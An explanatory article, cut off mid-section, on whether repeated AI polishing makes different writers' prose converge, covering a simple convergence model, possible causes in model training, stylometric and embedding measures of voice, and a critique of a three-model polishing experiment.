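# Does Repeated AI Editing Make Writers Sound Alike?

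## What it means for writers to converge, and how repeated editing could cause it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that can write and revise prose on request. People use LLMs to tidy essays, emails and reports, and some have the same text revised more than once. Researchers have begun to ask how this affects style, which is a writer's habits of wording, grammar and punctuation, and voice, which is the impression of a particular person that style gives a reader. Their main worry is that prose by different people may become more alike when it passes through the same few models, which is called convergence or homogenization. This loss would be more than a matter of taste, because psychologists and clinicians use differences in language as clues to personality and mental health, as Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Shrinking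 Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*.

Suppose Nora and Felix each write a page about a bad holiday. Nora writes the way she talks, with a "didn't" or a "we'd" in most sentences. Felix writes long, careful sentences and rarely uses contractions. Each asks the same model to polish the page, then to polish the result. A friend reads the final versions and says the model has made Nora and Felix sound the same. The friend may be right, but the remark combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

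- The edited page has moved away from the draft. The distance is the shift. Measuring it takes the same text before and after, and preferably a human editor's version as well, since any edit moves a text somewhat.
- Nora's edited page is closer to Felix's than her draft was to his. Spread is how much texts by different writers differ from one another, and convergence is a fall in spread. To show it, a researcher has to compare writers with each other, before and after, and needs a good number of them, because any one pair can drift together by luck.
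- The second pass brought the pages closer still. (A pass, or round, is one complete revision.) This calls for the spread after each pass, for the same set of texts. Showing that the pages keep changing isn't enough.
- Nora and Felix now write differently on their own. Here the evidence has to be unaided writing from before and after a period of use, with a comparison group that did without the model. Trends in published prose can't settle it, because some of that prose has itself been through a model.

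### Moving a text and moving texts together

Nora uses 4 contractions per 100 words and Felix uses 1, a gap of 3. Suppose the editor removes one contraction per 100 words from each writer's page. Nora drops to 3 and Felix to 0, so the gap is still 3. If the editor instead moves each page halfway to a target of 2, Nora still drops to 3, but Felix rises to 1.5, and the gap shrinks to 1.5. A second pass of this kind takes Nora to 2.5 and Felix to 1.75, which leaves a gap of 0.75.

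You couldn't tell the two editors apart from Nora's page alone, since both take it from 4 contractions to 3. The pair's average is misleading, because the editor that causes no convergence changes it more. Striking out contractions lowers the average from 2.5 to 1.5, while moving halfway to the target lowers it only to 2.25. A finding that edited prose has fewer contractions or longer words is therefore evidence of a shift, but doesn't establish convergence.

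The halfway editor is a case of a simple rule:

x(t+1) = m + a(x(t) − m)

Here x(t) is a writer's count after t passes, m is the target, and a is the fraction of the distance to the target that remains after each pass. In the example, m is 2 and a is one half. Applying the rule t times gives x(t) = m + aᵗ(x(0) − m). When we subtract Felix's count from Nora's, m cancels, so the gap after t passes is aᵗ times the original gap. The target's value doesn't affect convergence, as long as it is the same for both writers.

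If a = 0, one pass puts both pages exactly on the target and a second pass has nothing left to do. If a = 1, nothing moves, however many passes there are. (The editor that strikes out one contraction also has a = 1, with a constant subtracted each time. It preserves the gap until Felix reaches zero, after which Nora comes down to meet him, for the dull reason that nobody can use fewer than no contractions.)

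When a is between 0 and 1, each pass closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so each removes less than the one before. The second pass removes a(1 − a) of the original gap, which is never more than a quarter. A heavy editor with a = 0.1 leaves 10% of the gap after one pass, and the second pass removes only another 9% of the original. With a gentle editor, a = 0.9, the effect of one pass might be hard to detect in a small experiment, but ten passes would leave just 35% of the gap.

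Real editing will break this rule in several ways. The target may depend on the text: a model might aim for more contractions in a memoir than in a scientific abstract, because the two differ in register, the level of formality that suits a situation. If Nora's target were 3 and Felix's 1, the gap would settle at 2. Models also choose words partly at random, which preserves some spread. The value of a may also change, since a model may alter its own output much less than it altered the human draft, or may keep altering it indefinitely.

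### Where a target could come from

The rule assumes that there is a target, so it assumes that the model has a preferred style, meaning habits its output tends toward unless something in the request prevents it. There is good evidence that models have one. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about the first 500 words of several thousand human texts, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with what the author wrote next. OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses (such as "leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives at 2.1 times. These habits persisted even with a long sample of the author's prose to imitate, but the task was continuation, and the effect of editing may differ.

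It is much less clear why models have such a style. Developers usually build a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model. Developers then tune the base model, first on example answers to instructions and then, typically, on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

Some researchers suspect that pretraining makes models' writing less varied. Sourati and colleagues write that training a model to produce the most likely continuation inherently favors dominant patterns. This conjecture is a little hasty, because pretraining rewards correct probabilities. If a third of writers would put a dash at some point in a sentence, the model scores best by giving the dash a probability of one third. A program that drew words according to those probabilities would use dashes about as often as people do.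 Imperfect training can make a model's output either more or less varied than the language it is learning. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained thousands of small models on samples from an artificial language whose true variety they knew. Models trained on the smallest samples were more varied than the language, but over most of the range of sample sizes the models were less varied.

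The case against preference tuning is more developed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from the psychological finding that people like what is familiar, and propose that raters give typical text a small bonus. In their model the reward for an answer is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. To estimate α they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the more typical answer still tended to get the higher helpfulness score (α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model they used to gauge typicality). Tuning also carries a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the base model. The best possible tuned model under those terms is

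p_tuned ∝ p_base^γ × exp(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes the base model's more common wordings even more common, even when they are no better than the alternatives. Suppose two wordings are equally good and the base model uses them 60% and 40% of the time. With γ = 2 the split becomes 69% to 31%, and with γ = 5 it becomes 88% to 12%.

The algebra in *Verbalized Sampling* is sound, but the claims that real tuning comes close to this optimum and that the bonus is a bias remain conjecture. The bonus might instead reflect clarity, since the more typical of two equally correct answers may be easier to read.

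Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on particular words. They compared a small Llama model (Meta's family of models) before and after tuning, and listed the words that had become more common. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million. They then made 30 pairs of scientific abstracts, matched as closely as possible in content and length, with many of these words in one version and few in the other. They recruited 400 people from the kinds of countries where AI companies often hire raters, and excluded about half the possible ratings, mostly because people had failed attention checks. In the remaining ratings, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time, which is a tiny preference. Juzek and Ward suggest that tuning entrenches such small preferences at scale, but they did not tune a model on their ratings,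 so it is still a hypothesis that a preference this small could lead to an eightyfold increase in a word's use.

Other results suggest that preference ratings aren't the only cause. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that models' answers to open-ended questions were already strikingly similar after tuning on example answers, before any preference tuning. When they added one copy of an odd metaphor for each of five topics (such as "time is a sandwich") to a set of about a thousand training examples, the tuned model still compared time to a river in 48 of 100 attempts. With five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor, the model adopted it. They conclude that the sameness is latent in the base model and that tuning mostly brings it out. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, put more emphasis on the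 tuning data. They compared two versions of the Olmo 3 model that went through the same sequence of tuning steps on different data. After the step that uses example answers, one had lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning and the other 38%.

These experiments are limited as evidence about style because they mostly concern variety of ideas, and their results on wording are inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording held steady or rose as variety of meaning fell, whereas *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* reports less variety of both vocabulary and syntax in preference-tuned models.

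They also mostly measure how much a model's answers to one request resemble each other, but Nora and Felix make two different requests. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measures both kinds of variety. Tuning on human feedback substantially reduced variety among answers to the same input, but reduced variety across different inputs only on some measures. A model could give Nora the same edit of her page every time she asked, and give Felix the same edit of his, and still leave them 3 contractions apart.

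### Who writes the first version

In the cases discussed so far, a person writes a full draft and the model revises it. This is polishing, and repeated editing in the strict sense means doing it more than once. Sourati and colleagues studied a single round of polishing on texts including stories and scientific abstracts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) covers 86 student-style essays for which human revisions also exist, and *Voice Under Revision* (2026) covers personal narratives. Drafts by different people start out different, and the model's revisions can make them more alike.

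Co-writing with suggestions works differently. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write short argumentative essays. Writers could press TAB to see five possible continuations, then accept one, edit it or ignore them all. The model supplied roughly a third of the characters in the finished essays. The program never rewrote what people typed themselves, so the essays could become more alike only through the inserted text or because people began to type differently. Padmakumar and He found no sign that people typed differently, though they caution that repeated use over time might change this.

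In post-editing, the model writes the draft first and the person then revises it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people supply details for texts such as wedding vows or an apology letter, then rework the model's draft until it sounded like them. The texts start close to the model's style and people's edits make them differ more from one another, so spread rises during editing. The question is whether it reaches the level of unaided writing. Even if post-edited texts vary less than unaided ones, that is little evidence of what a model would do to a finished human draft.

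Baumler and colleagues also note that a text can move closer to one style without moving equally far from another, because style has many separate features. For example, Nora could put all her contractions back into a model's draft but keep all of its participial clauses.

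## How to measure whether a text still sounds like its author

Researchers can't measure voice directly, so they measure habits that contribute to it. Most of their methods come from stylometry, the statistical study of style, which is mainly used to identify authors. A habit can be very useful for identifying a writer even if her friends have never noticed it, so an edit can make a page stop sounding like her to them without changing that habit.

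### Counting habits

The simplest method is to measure some features of the text before and after editing, typically contractions, first-person pronouns, commas, dashes and sentence length. Function words, which are common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "I", are especially popular because every text contains plenty of them and they depend less on the topic than nouns do.

Counts are easy to check. If Nora's page has lost a contraction, anyone can find where. But someone has to choose which features to count, and the result holds only for those. *Voice Under Revision*, for example, reports that three models moved 13 markers in the same direction. Those markers came from earlier research on style, and another 13 might have moved less uniformly.

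Lexical diversity is easy to misread because it measures only how little a single text repeats its words. The simplest version divides the number of different words by the total, which gives longer texts lower scores because words recur as a text goes on. Others, such as MTLD, correct for length. If a model replaces both Nora's three uses of "nice" and Felix's three uses of "pleasant" with "charming", "delightful" and "idyllic", each page becomes more diverse even though the two pages become more alike.

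Researchers often convert changes into effect sizes so that they can compare different features, such as commas and contractions. The usual one, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The result depends heavily on which standard deviation is used. Suppose every page loses almost exactly one contraction per 100 words, and the drafts' contraction rates have a standard deviation of 2. Dividing by that gives d = 0.5. If the losses themselves have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by that instead gives d = 10. The second figure is larger because the loss is nearly the same on every page, not because it is large compared with the differences between writers. *Voice Under Revision* uses the standard deviation of the texts for vocabulary and punctuation, and that of the changes for contractions, pronouns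 and emotion words, so you can't compare its effect sizes across those two sets.

Even a whole profile of function words can mislead. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, had a model write posts in the styles of 50 bloggers and compared the frequencies of 60 function words, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Texts by the same blogger averaged 0.742 and texts by different bloggers 0.695. The model's posts averaged between 0.741 and 0.761, depending on the condition. In the 0.741 condition, the model had seen only a summary of what to write about and none of the blogger's writing, so judging by this measure alone, a model can write like people it has never read. Sawant's explanation is that models use function words in roughly average proportions, which makes their texts fairly similar to everyone's.

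### Burrows' Delta

Burrows' Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002, combines many such counts into one distance. Take the n most common words in a collection of texts. For each word i, find its average frequency μᵢ across the collection and the standard deviation σᵢ. Then convert the word's frequency in each text, fᵢ, into a number of standard deviations above or below the average, zᵢ = (fᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ. Delta is the mean absolute difference between two texts on these standardized scores:

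Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here is an example with three words. Real applications use a hundred or more. Frequencies are per 100 words, with z in brackets.

| Word | Collection average (σ) | Nora's draft | Felix's draft | Nora's edited page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 5 (1) | 4 (−1) | 6 (+1) | 5 (0) |
| of | 2.5 (0.5) | 2 (−1) | 3.5 (+2) | 2.5 (0) |
| I | 3 (2) | 6 (+1.5) | 1 (−1) | 4 (+0.5) |

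The distance between the two drafts is (2 + 3 + 2.5)/3 = 2.5. Nora's edited page is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 from her draft and (1 + 2 + 1.5)/3 = 1.5 from Felix's. It is still closer to her draft than to his, but it has moved a good way towards his. Nora and Felix differ by 5 uses of "I" and only 1.5 of "of", but "of" adds more to the distance because standardizing gives more weight to words whose frequency varies less from person to person.

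Delta works badly on short texts. *Voice Under Revision* cites a usual minimum of 2,500 to 5,000 words, but its own narratives average 244. An average writer would use "of" about 6 times in 244 words, and chance alone would often make it 4 or 8. A difference of two uses is 0.8 per 100 words, or 1.6 standard deviations in the table. In 4,000 words, the same writer would use "of" about 100 times, give or take 10, and a difference of 10 uses is only half a standard deviation. The Delta of a single edited email is therefore mostly noise, though averaging over hundreds of short texts can still show how editing affects the group.

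### Style embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. What counts as similar depends on how researchers train the program that produces the embedding. For a style embedding, they usually show the program positive pairs of texts, which should share a style, and negative pairs, which shouldn't. Training adjusts the program to place the texts in positive pairs closer together than those in negative pairs. After enough pairs, it can also place texts by authors who weren't in the training data.

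*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, describes how the main systems use different pairs of texts for training. LUAR, from 2021, uses texts by the same author as positive pairs and texts by different authors as negative pairs. One common version was trained on over 300 million Reddit comments by a million users, according to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). The weakness of this method is that people return to the same subjects. If Nora posts about sailing and Felix about chess, the program can tell them apart by words like "mast" and "bishop" without learning anything about style.

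A 2022 model by Anna Wegmann and colleagues was trained on examples where matching comments by subject gives the wrong answer. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) explains that each example has three comments. The first two are by one author but come from different conversations, while the third is by someone else but comes from the same conversation as the first. The model has to place the author's two comments closer together, even though the first and third are more likely to share a subject. StyleDistance, from 2025, goes further by using artificial examples, which let its makers vary style while holding content fixed.

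To compare two embeddings u and v, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The same distance can mean different things in different models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) measured distances between reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers. Under LUAR, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people, and the threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265. Under Wegmann's model, the corresponding figures were 0.078, 0.330 and 0.121. A distance of 0.15 would therefore be closer than average for a single author under LUAR, but large enough to suggest two different authors under Wegmann's model.

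Rivera Soto and colleagues tested 40 systems on 96 datasets and found no overall winner. Two of the three researchers had helped to build LUAR or Wegmann's model. In one group of tests, the score was the chance that a system would rate two texts by one author as more similar than two texts by different authors, so guessing would score 50%. When topic could help, LUAR scored 87%, Wegmann's model 79% and StyleDistance 76%. When it couldn't, LUAR fell to 61%, Wegmann's model to 66% and StyleDistance to 62%. LUAR's lead therefore depended on topic, and none of the three models did very well without it.

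Training a model to ignore topic has a drawback too. Wegmann's model mostly captures punctuation, capital letters and the spelling of contractions, according to *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024). If an editor only corrected Nora's apostrophes, the model might place the edited page far from her original, even though the rhythm of her sentences had not changed. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), which examines LUAR's method, says that completely separating style from topic "may be beyond reach".

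Polishing mostly keeps a page's subject, so an embedding that captures topic as well as style is likely to understate how much the page has changed from its draft. It is also likely to make convergence harder to see, because the embeddings of a page about sailing and a page about chess stay apart however similar the pages' styles become.

The problem is much worse with ordinary embeddings, which are trained to capture meaning. Suppose Nora writes, "We'd missed the ferry so we just sat there and ate crisps," and the model returns, "Having missed the ferry, we remained at the terminal and shared some crisps." The sentences mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings should be very similar. *Voice Under Revision* reports average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between narratives and their rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, even though the rewrites differed greatly in style. A similarity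 of 0.9 on such an embedding is therefore good evidence that a page kept its content but almost no evidence that it kept its voice. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the leading embeddings for meaning, did slightly worse on their tests of style than plain counts of function words.

### What to compare an edited page with

Two pages that Nora writes on different days without help will differ in style, so the distance between her draft and the edited version means little until we know how much her writing normally varies.

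It also helps to compare the edited page with her other writing, because the page and her draft share a subject and probably whole sentences, which alone will make them look close. Suppose that under LUAR the average distance from her other pieces is 0.20 for her draft, 0.28 for the edited page, and 0.37 for Felix's writing. The edit has then moved her page nearly half of the way from her usual style to a stranger's.

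If possible, the baseline should come from Nora's own writing. Gupta and Ishihara selected the 100 most consistent reviewers, whose reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. A distance of 0.20 would be a marked change for them, but it is ordinary for reviewers in general. Even for a typical reviewer, some pairs of reviews by the same person are further apart than some pairs by different people.

Baselines also depend on the amount of text. In *PersonalBench*, a longer account of the experiment with 50 bloggers, Sawant (2026) reports that the average LUAR similarity between different bloggers was 0.398 for single posts and 0.626 when five posts from each were pooled. A score of 0.5 would therefore be above the average for different bloggers with single posts but below it with five. Pooling also made the measure more accurate. Two samples by the same blogger scored as more similar than two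 by different bloggers 76% of the time with single posts, which averaged about 200 words, and 96% of the time with five posts pooled.

The model's imitations did badly against the five-post baseline. Their similarity to the blogger they imitated was between 0.484 and 0.508, while real posts by that blogger scored 0.756 and posts by other people scored 0.626. Without the baselines, a score of 0.5 might have looked like partial success. A mid-sized model wrote these posts from scratch, so they don't show what happens to a human draft.

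High scores need checking too. In Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, six models wrote new reviews in the style of particular customers. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, with a third of its reviews on the same-author side of the threshold, but it did so largely by copying. Under the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, whereas the customers' own reviews shared 58 with each other. Keeping the author's sentences is good in editing, but an average score for the page can hide the ones that were rewritten. If an editor leaves four of every five sentences unchanged and rewrites the fifth entirely in its own style, the page will still score well.

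### Picking the author out of a crowd

Another approach is to test whether a measure can match a rewrite to its original among many texts. *Voice Under Revision* compared each rewritten narrative with all 300 originals, using letter-sequence statistics and average word length, and checked whether the nearest original was the rewrite's source. Guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. The measure correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 1.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Burrows' Delta gave similar results (15.7%, 2.3% and 0.3%), so the choice of features doesn't seem to explain the low match rates.

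These numbers are striking, but they are evidence of shift, which can occur without convergence. Suppose a third writer, Priya, uses 3 contractions per 100 words. The editor that strikes out one contraction leaves Nora at 3 too, so her edited page is now closest to Priya's draft, and the match fails even though the writers have not converged. With the halfway editor, the test can miss real convergence. If Nora and Felix are the only candidates, both edited pages still match their own drafts, although the gap between the two writers has halved. Subtracting the average shift from every edited page before matching would correct the false match with Priya, but detecting the smaller gap between Nora and Felix requires a measure of spread.

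Matching a text to its author is harder than matching it to its source because it requires at least one other text by each person. Baumler and colleagues had two unaided texts from each of their 81 participants. For each text, they ranked 81 candidates, one of which was by the same person. LUAR ranked the right candidate first 45% of the time, Wegmann's model 28% and StyleDistance 25%. Random guessing would do so about 1% of the time. LUAR may again have benefited from topic, but what people choose to mention in an apology or a wedding speech is arguably part of how they sound.

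No model had edited these texts, so 45% is about the highest rate to expect after editing. If the rate for edited texts were 30%, the loss would be 15 points (from 45%), not 70 (from 100%). Baumler and colleagues used the test to choose LUAR for their main analysis, then repeated the analysis with Wegmann's model. The effects had the same direction with both models but differed in size, which is a good reason to distrust the precise size of any such effect.

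### Measuring spread

Levene's test compares the spread of two groups of texts, one feature at a time. It takes each text's distance from its group's average and checks whether these distances are smaller in one group than in another. Suppose Felix, Priya, Nora and a fourth writer use 1, 3, 4 and 4 contractions per 100 words. The average is 3, and the distances from it are 2, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1. After the halfway edit the counts are 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 3, and the average distance is 0.5. The test then works out how easily chance could produce such a drop. With four writers it very easily could. (The standard test also ignores the fact that each edited page belongs with a particular draft, which wastes information.)

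For many features at once, researchers can average each feature to find the group's centre, then compute the texts' mean distance from it. Or they can average the similarity of all pairs of texts by different writers, as Baumler and colleagues did with LUAR. The two approaches are closely related. With straight-line distance, the mean squared distance between two texts in a large group is about twice the mean squared distance from the centre.

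Different measures of spread can seem to contradict each other more than they do. *Voice Under Revision* applied Levene's test to 58 features and found that Claude's rewrites had less variance than the originals on 78% of them, with a median reduction of 26%. But the mean distance from the centre fell by only 9%. The two figures differ partly because variance is in squared units. A 26% fall in variance is a 14% fall in standard deviation, which is fairer to compare with the 9%. Some of the remaining difference may come from the features on which the rewrites became more varied.

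A few mistakes can make a measurement of convergence misleading. Standardizing the drafts and the edited pages separately sets the standard deviation of every feature to 1 in both groups, which removes any convergence from the data. The scale has to come from the drafts and stay fixed through every round. Length can also mislead, because if a model makes everyone's page longer, the pages may look more alike simply because counts from longer texts are less noisy. Treating pairs of writers as independent overstates the sample size. Eighty-one writers form 3,240 pairs, but a few unusual writers affect many of those pairs. Sawant handled a similar problem by resampling whole authors when estimating uncertainty.

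In Sawant's experiment, imitations of different bloggers had an average LUAR similarity of 0.858, compared with 0.626 between the real bloggers, so the imitations were much less varied. They still kept some trace of each blogger, since two imitations of the same blogger were more similar than imitations of two different bloggers 92% of the time. But the imitations were all far in style from any of the real bloggers.

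### Detectors, model judges and readers

AI detectors estimate how likely it is that a model wrote a text. Baumler and colleagues used the detector Pangram alongside LUAR. A detector can help show that a text has moved towards the style of models, but its score doesn't measure how closely the text resembles the author's own writing. A human copy-editor could remove everything distinctive from Nora's page without raising the score. Detectors can also be poor at measuring degrees of change. One participant reworked a model's apology letter, with edits amounting to about a third of its words, and the Pangram score fell by 0.999, nearly the whole scale. The letter's LUAR similarity to the participant's own writing rose by 0.2.

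A language model can also be asked which text sounds more like the author. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o five samples of a student's writing and two further texts on the same question, one of them by that student. GPT-4o chose correctly 89.5% of the time, but only 76% with a single sample and no request for an explanation. Three people without special training chose correctly 85.4% of the time on a set of 100 choices, and Wegmann's model 78.5%. When GPT-4o instead rated one text at a time on a five-point scale, its accuracy fell to 55%, mainly because it gave most texts the same rating. This is a problem for studies of editing, where it would be convenient to rate a text separately before and after. Cho and colleagues also kept only the ten authors in each dataset whom GPT-4o identified most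 reliably, so their later results apply to people with unusually recognizable styles.

GPT-4o's advantage doesn't hold everywhere. Abbas took passages from Reinhart and colleagues' collection, each with the author's own continuation and a model's, and had GPT-4o and Wegmann's model pick the human one. When GPT-4o had also written the false continuation, it was right 68% of the time and Wegmann's model 82%. Results varied widely by genre. On fiction, GPT-4o scored 96% and Wegmann's model 70%. On podcast transcripts, Wegmann's model scored 100% and GPT-4o only 33%, below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4o may have mistaken its own tidy prose for the human's. The perfect score is a little suspicious, since transcripts often have peculiar punctuation, which Wegmann's model is best at recognizing.

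Sawant's judge, a smaller model called GLM-4, did worse. Given two real texts by the same blogger, it judged only 30% of the time that one person could have written both. Sawant also had it list five traits of each blogger's style and check new texts for them. GLM-4 found 43% of the traits in the bloggers' own posts and 54% in the best imitations. A model had produced those imitations by first describing the blogger's style and then following the description, so they were good at showing the sort of trait that a model lists. When GLM-4 listed the same blogger's traits again, the new list had little in common with the first.

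Across the 1,000 imitations, the trait score, LUAR and the function-word measure were almost uncorrelated (all correlations were below 0.07). Sawant concludes that they measure different things. That may be right, but LUAR scores varied little across the imitations, and low variation in one measure tends to lower its correlations with others. The measures might agree more on human drafts and their edited versions.

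Newer judges haven't clearly outperformed embeddings. In a small test by Rivera Soto and colleagues, the task was to find another text by the same author among many. The embedding LUAR ranked the right text first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. For now, it is probably safest to use both an embedding and a judge that chooses between pairs, after testing each on unedited texts of the same kind and length.

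All these tests treat the true author as the right answer. There is much less evidence on whether the measures agree with readers' judgments. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared a model judge with people who labelled stories for quality, genre, tone and style. The judge agreed with the people's combined labels 89.9% of the time overall, and the people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, though less often on genre, tone and style than on quality. However, labelling a story's tone is much easier than recognizing who wrote it. Baumler and colleagues asked writers how well each text captured their style, and the answers correlated only weakly with LUAR (r = 0.24).

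The readers in most of these experiments were strangers to the author, and they may be the wrong people to ask. Abbas describes an earlier experiment, *IMPersona*, in which models impersonated people in text chats with their acquaintances. The two best predictors of whether an acquaintance would notice were how often the pair normally texted each other and whether the acquaintance had used AI before.

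## One pass of polishing by three models

In a paper published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, Sourati and colleagues tested how a single pass of polishing affects how much a large group of texts vary. They took 1,000 short stories from Reddit and 1,000 computer science abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, all from before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had a model to write with. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemini Pro each rewrite every text.

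They used two main prompts with each model. One was just "Rephrase the following text". The other asked for "the best syntax and grammar, and other revisions that are necessary", which goes well beyond correcting mistakes. With GPT-3.5 they also tried ten more, including requests for polish, plain language and an academic style. (One story has a narrator tied to a chair who can still twist from side to side. In the academic version, "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".)

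No prompt mentioned the author's voice, and all the texts in any one comparison got the same prompt. The experiment therefore covers writers who make the same request. If Nora asked for a natural tone and Felix for an academic one, the different requests might keep their edited texts from sounding alike.

### The complexity score

Sourati and colleagues gave each text a score for writing complexity, which is the average of five features:

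- the Simpson index, the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same;
- Shannon entropy, which is higher when a word drawn at random from the text is harder to guess;
- the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total;
- hapax legomena, the words that occur only once;
- average dependency length, the distance between words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its subject.

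They then used Levene's test to compare the variance of this score among the originals with its variance among the rewrites.

Four of the five features measure how much a text repeats its words. None of them depends on which words the writer chose, or on contractions or punctuation, so Nora and Felix could have identical scores and still sound nothing alike. If the variance of this score falls, the texts have converged, but only in a narrow respect.

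Changes in length could also reduce the variance. Longer texts repeat more words, so some of the variance among the originals comes only from differences in length. If a model cuts the long stories and leaves the short ones alone, the scores will become more alike even if the style hasn't changed. Sourati and colleagues don't report a correction for this. They also don't explain how they put the five features on a common scale, and the comparison makes sense only if they used the same scale for originals and rewrites.

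### How far the variance fell

The paper's main result is that rewriting reduced the variance by 21–50%. The table gives the variance after rewriting for each combination of model and main prompt, with the change from the originals in brackets.

| Model and prompt | Reddit stories (0.0091 before) | arXiv abstracts (0.0090 before) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, rephrase | 0.0045 (−50%) | 0.0064 (−29%) |
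| Llama 3, grammar | 0.0069 (−24%) | 0.0111 (+23%) |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | 0.0063 (−31%) | 0.0070 (−22%) |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | 0.0068 (−25%) | 0.0071 (−21%) |
| Gemini, rephrase | 0.0076 (−16%) | 0.0071 (−21%) |
| Gemini, grammar | 0.0069 (−24%) | 0.0074 (−18%) |

The variance fell most when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, halving from 0.0091 to 0.0045. The standard deviation fell by about 30%, from 0.095 to 0.067. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in variance runs from 22% to 57%, so the estimate isn't very precise even with 1,000 stories.

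An editor that moved every score 30% of the way to a shared target (a = 0.7) would have this effect. A second pass of the same kind would leave 49% of the original gap between any two stories. The 49% figure is an extrapolation, because the experiment stopped after one pass.

Ten of the twelve changes are statistically significant falls in variance. One of the ten, Gemini's grammar prompt on abstracts, is a fall of only 18%, so the headline range is slightly too narrow. Gemini's rephrasing of the Reddit stories also reduced the variance, but by an amount that chance could easily produce (p = 0.145). The other exception is Llama 3, which had the largest effect on the stories but increased the variance of the abstracts when given the grammar prompt. This increase is just short of significance on Levene's test (p = 0.066), but its confidence interval excludes zero, so it is probably real. A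 few odd rewrites might be enough to cause it, because squaring gives a lot of weight to texts far from the average.

Most of the p-values for the falls in variance lie between 0.01 and 0.05, which is weak evidence across twelve tests. After a strict correction for multiple tests, only Llama 3's two rephrasings would remain significant. But eleven of the twelve variances fell, and Levene's test ignores the pairing of rewrites with originals. The overall direction is hard to dismiss, though the individual percentages are rough.

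On Reddit, GPT-3.5 also reduced the variance under all ten additional prompts, by between 18% and 45%. The results for abstracts were less consistent. When the prompt asked for better fluency, their variance was 0.0090 both before and after polishing, yet the difference in spread was significant by Levene's test (p = 0.009). This can happen because the test uses plain distances, while variance uses squared ones. Most of the abstracts may have moved closer to the average while a few moved much farther from it.

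Sourati and colleagues chose Reddit and arXiv for the main experiment because their separate study of texts published over time had found the strongest link between AI use and falling variance in those two sources. The headline range therefore comes from the sources where they had most reason to expect an effect. They repeated the test on four other collections, and the results varied widely. All six combinations of model and main prompt reduced the variance in speeches from the US Congress, by 23% to 58%. None of the six changes was significant in a set of 711 short essays by only 57 people.

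The collection most relevant to voice is probably the 2,348 stream-of-consciousness essays by students. Gemini reduced the variance of these essays by 26% with one main prompt and 41% with the other. GPT-3.5 barely changed it with either, and its "polish" prompt made no significant difference. With this many essays, a fall of a quarter would have been easy to detect. Sourati and colleagues describe the effect as "insensitive to the exact form of prompting" and say that it holds across the other collections. That seems too strong, because one of the three models mostly failed to produce the effect on the most personal writing they had.

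They also counted particular kinds of words in GPT-3.5's rephrasings, a measure closer to what a reader would notice. The variance of pronoun use fell by 65% in a collection of Facebook posts and by 18% in the student essays. Swear words nearly disappeared from both, so the variance in how often writers swore fell sharply too. Most other categories also became less varied, but there were exceptions, such as positive emotion words in the congressional speeches, whose variance more than doubled.

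### Guessing who wrote a text

If different writers' texts become more alike, it should be harder to tell what sort of person wrote them. Sourati and colleagues tested this on four collections of texts that included information about the writers. The congressional speeches came with each speaker's age, gender and party. The student essays came with the writers' scores on a personality questionnaire, the Facebook posts with scores for moral values, and the 711 short essays with scores for empathy.

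They trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to infer these traits from the original texts. They then applied the classifiers to originals not used in training and to the models' rewrites of those originals.

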